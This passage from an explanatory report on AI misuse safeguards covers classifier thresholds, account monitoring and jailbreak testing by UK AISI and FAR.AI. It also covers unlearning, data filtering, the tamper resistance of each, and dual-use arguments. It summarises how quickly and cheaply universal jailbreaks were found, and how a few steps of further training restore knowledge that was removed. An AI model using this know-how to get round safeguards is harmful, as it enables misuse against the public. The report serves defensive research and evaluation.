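Moving from the middle to the low threshold catches four more malicious conversations but disturbs 900,000 more innocent ones, or 225,000 for each extra catch. That could be worthwhile if the four people wanted help with a pandemic virus, but clearly not if they wanted to cheat in an exam.

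A second check is often a better solution. Suppose a slower model examines everything the middle setting flags, keeps 95% of the true alarms and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones. About 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so one in 12 is real, and a small team could review them. The second check would, however, miss another five real cases.

Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the safeguards sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic changed the safeguards in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer such switches on biology questions. Either a higher threshold or a more accurate classifier could cause a drop like that, but a higher threshold would also miss more harmful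 requests.

SecureBio, an outside tester, measured this tradeoff in two OpenAI models. With safeguards on, each model received biology requests that it should refuse and others that it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but let through 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The share of harmful requests that got through therefore roughly halved, while the share of harmless requests blocked rose nearly fivefold.

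### Watching accounts and repairing gaps

Companies also monitor accounts over time because a single conversation often doesn't show what a person intends. Someone who asks about a toxin once may be a nurse, but someone who has asked forty times in a week and been refused thirty times deserves a closer look.

When an OpenAI account crosses a set level of risk, an automated system, and sometimes a person, reviews it in more depth. The company can then watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or hacking abilities, or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by end user, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without shutting out the business's other users.

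Monitoring over time requires the company to keep records. Anthropic now retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it will use the data only for safety, log every time staff look at it, and delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Customers with confidential work still have to trust the company more than they did before.

Monitoring has a useful property that a single filter lacks. Suppose a monitor notices only 20% of the harmful conversations it sees, and an attacker needs 20 of them:

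chance of noticing him at least once = 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

This assumes that he uses one account and that the monitor has an independent chance of catching him in each conversation. If he has found a way to disguise his requests that fools the monitor every time, twenty conversations are no riskier for him than one.

OpenAI also has a round-the-clock team that repairs gaps after someone finds them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a protection and then tests the jailbreak again. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for automated searches for such gaps. Outsiders may still find gaps that these searches miss, and OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks will always exist.

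### How hard safeguards are to defeat

The most worrying jailbreaks are *universal* ones, which work on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested by its December 2025 report. But the effort required had changed greatly. For two leading models released six months apart, its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than 7 hours for the other.

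That is a big improvement on the early days. Clifford recounts that OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety, and people got past its safeguards within a day of its release. It is also an improvement on the mid-2025 safeguards that most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had no trouble with.

Progress against jailbreaks has been very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of UK AISI estimates that a jailbreak takes five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This fits with the US Government Accountability Office's tests, in which testers succeeded with questions about a bombing and the electrical grid. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

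More capable models are not automatically safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. How much work the developer had put into its defences, and on which topics, mattered more. This is encouraging because it means a company with weak safeguards could improve them if it chose to.

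Tests in 2026 support the same conclusion. In the spring, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. UK AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short initial test. The 1,000 hours can't be compared directly with UK AISI's time on GPT-5.5, because they are the total for many people's failed attempts, while UK AISI's figure is how long a few specialists took to succeed.

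FAR.AI, a research non-profit, made a fairer comparison in July by running the same automated attacks on four models. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one that met that threshold in every field at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

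The gap between the companies is large, but $14,000 is not much money for a ransomware gang, let alone a government. FAR.AI's figures also assume an attacker with little skill. On some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten.

Official testers, however, have advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, showed it the monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some protections and account enforcement so that the institute could test the rest. An outsider would need longer to get past the safeguards and might lose their account while trying.

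### Is an imperfect safeguard useless?

A sceptic can reasonably argue that if experts defeat every safeguard within hours or days, a determined attacker will too, and refusals will stop only legitimate users such as students and nurses.

Refusals still help, because most people who want to do harm are not determined experts. Many will give up after a few refusals, some will lack the skill to get further, and others will stop for fear that the company will report them. Even those who get one answer usually need many more. OpenAI places barriers throughout the steps that lead to severe harm, so an attacker who completes one step may still fail at another. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

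Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, turn this argument into a calculation. A developer has experts attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort an attacker would need, and enters that estimate into a model of how much the AI would help people do harm. The estimated risk can be low even if the safeguards are imperfect.

The result depends heavily on who gets through. Suppose that 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack. With that help, 97 of them would each have a 0.1% chance of success, and three skilled ones would each have a 5% chance. The safeguards stop all 97 and none of the three:

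without safeguards: 97 × 0.1% + 3 × 5% ≈ 0.25 expected attacks a year

with safeguards: 3 × 5% = 0.15 expected attacks a year

In this example, which uses invented figures, the safeguards stop 97% of the people but remove only about 40% of the risk. A 40% cut would still be well worth having, but the number of users a company has blocked doesn't measure how much danger it has prevented.

So the reply works best for impulsive people, those with little skill, and anyone whose plan needs months of help. It is weak for state groups and rich criminals, who can pay specialists and open new accounts. The platform that Anthropic banned for giving scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude was back within days. Detection does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. It also comes too late if one answer is enough, as with a deepfake that may do its harm before anyone reviews the account.

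If one company's model refuses, an attacker can also try another's, and FAR.AI's results suggest that he might not have to spend much. Strong safeguards on the best models still delay misuse if the alternatives are less capable. UK AISI calls the interval before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare.

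The reply fails for someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he can remove or avoid all of these layers. The only safeguard left inside the model is that it never learned a dangerous capability or has since lost it.

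## Erasing knowledge or never teaching it

*Capability removal* aims to make a model unable to help with an attack, even if someone gets past its refusals. Developers have two main ways to attempt it. *Unlearning* is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. *Data filtering* leaves chosen material out of the data from which a model first learns. Unlearning is much cheaper because the model already exists, while with filtering, developers must decide what is dangerous before spending months on training.

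Both approaches matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can train those further. *Tamper resistance* is how much data and computing it takes to restore a removed ability through further training. Researchers measure it in training steps (single adjustments of the weights), in *tokens* (the words and word fragments a language model reads), or in the price of the computing.

### Why there is nothing to delete

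A database keeps each fact in its own record, so someone can delete one record without changing the others. A neural network has no such records. Each answer depends on many weights, and those same weights help produce many other answers.

A toy model with only two weights, a = 5 and b = 3, shows the problem. It answers three questions:

question 1: a + b = 8

question 2: a − b = 2

question 3: 2a + b = 13

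Deleting either weight would ruin all three answers. A more careful edit, raising a to 6 and lowering b to 2, changes answer 2 to 4 and keeps answer 1 at 8, but it also changes answer 3 to 14. No change to these weights alters answer 2 alone. A real model has billions of weights, but it also uses them for a huge number of facts and skills at once.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models. Unrelated concepts share neurons, so editing one concept can damage others. Harmful and harmless questions in a field such as virology also use the same vocabulary, and a model processes them similarly until its deeper layers.

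A model may also rely on different weights to use the same fact in different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) identified weights that a model needs to use one fact in one kind of task. Removing those weights should leave the fact usable in other tasks, so finding one set of weights that a fact depends on does not necessarily mean finding them all.

### The usual objective

Ordinary training lowers a number called the *loss*, or error, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The error is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct token a 50% probability, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

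Unlearning needs two collections of text. The *forget set* covers the knowledge to erase, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the *retain set* covers what the model should keep, such as ordinary web pages. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a common objective:

total = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

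The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make this total as low as possible. Because of the minus sign, worse predictions on the forget set lower the total. The second term raises the total when the model gets worse at everything else, and α sets how much. Suppose an adjustment raises the forget error by 2 and the retain error by 0.5. With α = 1 the total falls by 1.5, so the adjustment is an improvement, but with α = 5 the total rises by 0.5, so it is not.

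If α is too low, the model can meet the objective by losing all ability to write. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used such an objective on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its score on hazardous biology fell to the level of guessing, but its conversation rating also fell, from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3.

Other methods target the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads text, rather than the words it predicts. The best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its activations move towards a random pattern when it reads hazardous text and stay close to their original values when it reads anything else.

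Testers first check that the model does badly on questions about the erased subject and as well as before on general ones. These results don't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. Deeb and Roger propose a strict definition of removal. For example, if unlearning has really removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should be no different from those of a model that had originally learned the date as 1949.

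Nobody can check that directly, so Deeb and Roger take a set of facts that give no clues about each other and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. If it can now answer those too, unlearning must have left them in the model, because the retraining didn't include them.

### The hopes of 2024

For years, unlearning research dealt mostly with privacy and copyright. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a public test for dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,700 questions.

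The questions test for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge, or knowledge someone would need to learn first, and removed anything sensitive. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could help, because the test does not measure whether a model can combine facts into a working plan.

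Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, an early version of RMU. They recorded the numbers inside the model when a prompt described it as an expert in a dangerous subject and when a prompt described it as a novice. They used the difference as the direction in which to push those numbers whenever the model read hazardous text.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
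| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so both models lost nearly all the knowledge the hazardous questions tested, while keeping most of their general knowledge. The method also looked robust. An automated attack that got answers out of the original Yi model in under 50 rounds produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 rounds.

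But the Zephyr model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need, and the general score did not reflect this loss. Li and colleagues did not try to erase chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### Why the knowledge came back

Later in 2024, Deeb and Roger applied their test to RMU and two other methods. After retraining on some of the facts, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the rest, so the methods had left most of the knowledge in the weights.

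Che and colleagues then compared eight methods of erasing knowledge and found that 16 steps of further training could undo state-of-the-art methods. The method that best balanced forgetting with general ability had cut the model's biology score from 70% to 26%. Attacks that only changed the questions raised it to 28%, while tampering with the model itself raised it to 66%. Another method held the score to 36% under attack, but it left the model barely able to write.

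Unlearning can still help a company that runs its own service, where users can usually only ask questions, but it gives little protection once people have the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research that found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide a model's knowledge instead of removing it.

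People can even undo unlearning by accident, since harmless training on an unrelated subject sometimes restores the erased knowledge. A firm that trains an unlearned model on its own paperwork might restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology without noticing.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Most of the variation among these lists follows a few shared patterns, much as most of the variation in people's clothing measurements comes from overall size. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these dominant patterns, and further training quickly changes it back. Their theory gives an approximate formula:

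share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

Here c is a constant, and the variance measures how much the lists of numbers differ along one pattern. By the time a dominant pattern has recovered 90%, a pattern with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed an unlearning method that targets the minor patterns, and tested it on the cybersecurity questions with an 8-billion-parameter model.

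| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 57.6% (never unlearned) | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with minor patterns | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Combination of 2025 techniques | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| The same combination with minor patterns | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The new idea hardly helped RMU by itself. Most of the improvement came from the 2025 techniques, and working on the minor patterns then lowered the score by more than five further points. The best result is close to guessing, and the model keeps almost all of its general knowledge, so unlearning is no longer as fragile as it was in 2024. But this result comes from one model under one kind of attack, and the first version of RMU also looked robust until other researchers tried different attacks.

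### Deep Ignorance

A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so anyone who wants it to have that knowledge has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

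The filter has two stages. A program first checks every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. Because it reads so few documents, this stage used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

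For the main part of the training data, the team used the word list alone and removed everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents, because they preferred removing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology. They scored no better than chance when rating each possible answer separately. They did better in ordinary multiple choice, though still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues first dropped questions that a model could guess from the answers alone, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test. They saw no loss of general knowledge or common sense in the filtered models.

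The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. Further training on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in their prompts. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find the same passage without a model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring when someone needs help understanding the passage or combining it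 with twenty others.

Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the passages, so the two methods work well together. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood further training and open-book access at the same time.

The team also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This hardly helped, and often raised the models' scores. Even false biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

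Filtering training data seems to work for removing facts but not for preventing abusive output. Other researchers have found that leaving out abusive text does not reliably make it harder to prompt a model into producing abuse, and can make the model worse at recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because exact scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce an insult without precise knowledge.

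### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text. A filter for medical knowledge might discard an entire article about growing vegetables in water because it mentions *E. coli* once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. They either replaced each unwanted token with a blank marker or let the model read it without learning to predict it.

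They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they trained, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

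The model trained with blanked-out tokens scored near chance on medical exams and slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, but no lower in other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens of further training as restoring it after RMU. These results are more encouraging than those for document filtering, though they come from smaller models.

One objection to filtering is that a model has to know what is dangerous in order to refuse it, but in Rathi and Radford's experiment the effect on refusals depended on how the data was filtered. They trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model with blanked-out tokens refused about twice as many as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests, apparently because it only had to recognise an unfamiliar subject. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, and refused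 ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### DETER

Unlearning and filtering can also be used at the same time. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, November 2026) again used medicine as the stand-in and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This step applies the forget term of the unlearning objective while the model is still learning.

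They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

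For the largest model, the figure was about twice as high with token filtering as with filtering alone, and about one and a half times as high with filtering followed by RMU. DETER hardly affected general text, and it harmed performance on biology only slightly more than filtering alone did.

A ratio of 20 is less protective than it sounds. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen long books, and only 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small. On medical exam questions, the advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the further training. The trend is more promising, because the ratio rose with every increase in model size. Nobody has yet shown that it continues in larger models or with genuinely dangerous knowledge.

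### Filtering in biological models

Developers of biological design tools already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out certain viruses, and the developers of ESM3-open, the public version of a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Until recently, nobody had measured how the durability of such filters changes with model size.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, trained at five sizes with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers compared these rankings with laboratory results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

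| Parameters | Loss in ranking viral mutations | Computing cost to restore prediction of viral sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million and 35 million | Not significant | Under $1 |
| 150 million | Not significant | About $1 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | About $14 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47 to $79 |

The filter weakened viral abilities more in larger models and barely affected predictions for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability also cost more for larger models, but never more than $80. The costs for the smaller models are converted at the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest.

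The loss also varied widely among viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models predicted best. The ranking of mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, so filtering had less ability to remove and might have a larger effect on a stronger model.

Removing a small part of the data was surprisingly effective. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data, had more than 60% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the data. The models also learned little about an excluded family from the remaining ones. Restricting access to data on a few dangerous families could therefore work, but only for data that isn't public, and most protein sequences are already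 public.

### One training run, two models

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one filtered model for the public and one unfiltered model for vetted users, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive.

Shilov and colleagues therefore reserved a small part of a model's weights for the restricted subject. Text on that subject could change only the reserved weights, and the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero to make the restricted version. A developer could keep the complete version for approved users.

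Researchers tested this method by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Restoring its biology knowledge to the normal level took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their model had a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so a developer could switch on any combination. Producing five versions of the model took about as much computing as one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

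Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When only half the data had labels, the filtered model still predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. Once a module specialises in virology, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology too. This could matter a lot in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

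Modules would remove the abilities themselves from the public version, unlike the classifiers that separate Anthropic's Fable from Mythos. But a thief who stole the complete model would get everything, and production would be complicated. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

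### How the methods compare

| Method | Extra cost | Side effects | Tamper resistance | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning, 2024 | Small | Loses introductory virology and security | 16 steps | 34 billion |
| Unlearning, 2026 | Small | Almost none on a general test | Near guessing after one retraining test | 8 billion |
| Document filtering | Under 1% of training, but needs a new model | None found on general tests | Up to 10,000 steps | 6.9 billion |
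| Token filtering | Small, but needs a new model | Slightly weaker biology | 13 times RMU | 1.8 billion |
| DETER | Filtering plus one step in 50 | Slightly weaker biology | 20 times filtering | 1 billion |
| Removable modules | About one training run for all versions | Similar to filtering | Similar to filtering | 5 billion |
| Filtering in protein models | Needs a new model | Almost none on other proteins | Under $80 | 3 billion |

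The tamper resistance figures cannot be ranked against each other, because each study used its own subject, attack and definition of recovery. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions about biological threats, while DETER's ratio measures how well a model predicts medical papers. But within single studies, filtering has repeatedly resisted tampering better than RMU, the standard form of unlearning.

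Whether that is enough depends on what an attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that training of that length would cost less than $100 for anyone who already had suitable text. Computing is a weak barrier for now, but good data may be a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP cost $200,000 even though its material is fairly harmless, and they expect a truly dangerous collection to be harder to assemble. Little of this barrier remains when the data is public, as the protein results show.

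Restoring filtered knowledge also takes skill. A person who can only type questions into a downloaded chatbot will get much less from a filtered model than from one trained only to refuse, but a state laboratory has the data and engineers to teach the model what was left out. Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, whom biological safeguards mainly target, as long as nobody else restores the knowledge and shares the retrained model.

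All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than frontier models. As of August 2025, some frontier developers had said they filter their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect. Testing filtering directly at frontier scale would require training a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison, which would cost about as much as training the first.

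## Dual use: why the harmful part cannot be cut out cleanly

Before developers can filter training data or train a model to refuse, they have to decide what counts as dangerous. The dual-use argument is that nobody can draw that line cleanly, however good the technique for enforcing it. It has four premises:

1. Harmful tasks draw on knowledge that medicine, engineering and security work also need.
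2. A request often doesn't reveal who is asking, or why.
3. A harmful project can consist of parts that are each ordinary.
4. A capable reasoner can work out some missing knowledge from what remains, or from documents a user supplies.

If all four premises are true, removing a dangerous ability leaves part of the danger, takes away part of the value, or both. But each premise applies more to some harms than to others, so the argument is much stronger against some kinds of removal than against others.

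### Where the argument comes from

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether a filter could reliably judge a language model's output by its meaning. For computer programs, which language models can write, the general answer is no. By Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, such as maliciously. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses shows that the problem is also hard in practice.

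The paper also contains an early version of the third premise, that answers a filter permits can combine into something it would have blocked. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what those users do. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), proved that guaranteeing protection against such combinations also makes a model less useful to honest users.

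*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), is the best-known statement of the argument. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context, which the model cannot observe. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, can read just like an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the malicious part is the page behind the link. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as scanners that check links in incoming mail.

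Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to make because it is harmful in any setting. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't call refusal training useless. They and O'Keefe disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are.

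Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2024 essay that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that other steps were the hard ones. The Active Site trial of novices broadly fits that view for 2025 models. But the view is now dated, because Anthropic judged in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that they could not find anywhere else.

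*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering both requests and answers faces serious computational barriers. The result concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it may not cover classifiers that use the model's internal activations, like the ones OpenAI uses. A proof that no filter can be perfect also doesn't show how often a good filter fails.

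### A vaccine researcher

Anthropic finds harmful and beneficial biology hard to tell apart, and gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that knew nothing about how to grow pathogens or how venom works would be little help with either.

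But vaccine researchers don't need everything an attacker needs. Some study how a virus might come to spread more easily, so that they can recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Hardly any need to know how to release a virus over a city. The premise that researchers and attackers need the same knowledge is therefore true of most laboratory work, but much less true of the later stages of building a weapon.

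### A film-maker

A film-maker who puts an actor's face on a stunt double, with the consent of both, uses the same technique as a fraudster who puts an executive's face on an accomplice. The difference is the consent agreement, which is not part of the model's input. Asking users for a copy of the agreement wouldn't help much, because a fraudster can forge one.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then corrected themselves. A model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented, so the only sure way to block such images is to refuse to generate any intimate images. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

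The second premise therefore still allows an ability to be removed, but the removal also blocks harmless uses, and somebody has to judge how much those are worth. Face replacement falls somewhere between nude images and emails. Banning it would stop a lot of fraud and bullying, but would also take a legitimate tool from film studios and from documentary makers who disguise witnesses.

### A purchasing manager in Moscow

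The best real example of the third premise is a procurement case that involved no weapons science. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russia-based user who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchase documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, supposedly for biomedical work, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. He also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the National Guard.

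Anthropic found such activity especially hard to detect because each request looked mundane, whether it was for a price quote, a tender document or a list of suppliers. No developer could remove a model's ability to help with these requests without also removing its ability to write business letters.

The case also shows that harmful use can sometimes be told apart from legitimate use. The same user had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. The requests for quotes alone would have given a reviewer little evidence of this, but the briefings were close to a confession. Anthropic banned the account.

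Even without a confession, weak evidence can build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that one business user in a million buys for a weapons programme, and that each mundane request is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a buyer as from anyone else. If the requests are independent, the odds that the user is a weapons buyer are:

after 1 request: 1.5 in a million

after 10 requests: 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 in a million

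after 34 requests: 1.5³⁴ ≈ 970,000 in a million, or about even

Real requests from one person resemble each other, so each new one would add less than in this calculation. But it still shows how monitoring whole accounts can reveal a project made up of ordinary requests. Removing capabilities does not help here, because a model would need every one of those abilities for ordinary office work.

### A defender with their own code

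A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, but this example is more useful for testing the fourth premise.

An undiscovered software flaw cannot be in the training data, so no filter can remove it. The user supplies the code, and the model finds the flaw by working out what the code does. A developer could leave out every article about hacking and still have a model that finds flaws, because fixing them takes the same understanding. Filtering would probably do more to weaken the model's ability to exploit a flaw, which takes more specialised technique.

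The premise that a model can deduce the facts removed from its training data is weaker in biology, where most facts come from experiments. Protein models trained without one family of viruses learned little about it from the other families, and language models trained on filtered data could use a hazardous passage only if someone found it first.

### How much separation is enough

The strongest argument for removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that the removal doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a weapon requires 20 pieces of knowledge, and medicine also needs 18 of them. If the other two are essential to the weapon and hard to find elsewhere, removing just those two could stop the project as surely as removing all 20. The amount of overlap matters less than whether the specialised knowledge is necessary.

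Many scientists think some of the data is specialised enough to control. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. The protein experiments support this view, since removing a tiny part of the data achieved most of the effect of a much wider filter.

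Developers can also learn to separate harmless requests from harmful ones more precisely. To reduce Fable 5's false alarms in biology, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and retrained it. Far more questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork then got through. But as of August, the new classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it had not separated professional research in those fields from harmful requests.

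Another objection is that most attackers aren't experts. Someone who can divide a project into innocent-looking parts must already know which parts it needs and how they fit together, and learning that is much of the work. Glukhov and colleagues attribute this ability to "knowledgeable attackers." Anthropic makes the related point that a user who openly states a harmful aim is probably not very sophisticated. Safeguards can therefore stop many of the people who most need a chatbot's help, even if the second and third premises are true. This objection will weaken as models get better at planning, because a novice will need to know less about the parts and how they fit together.

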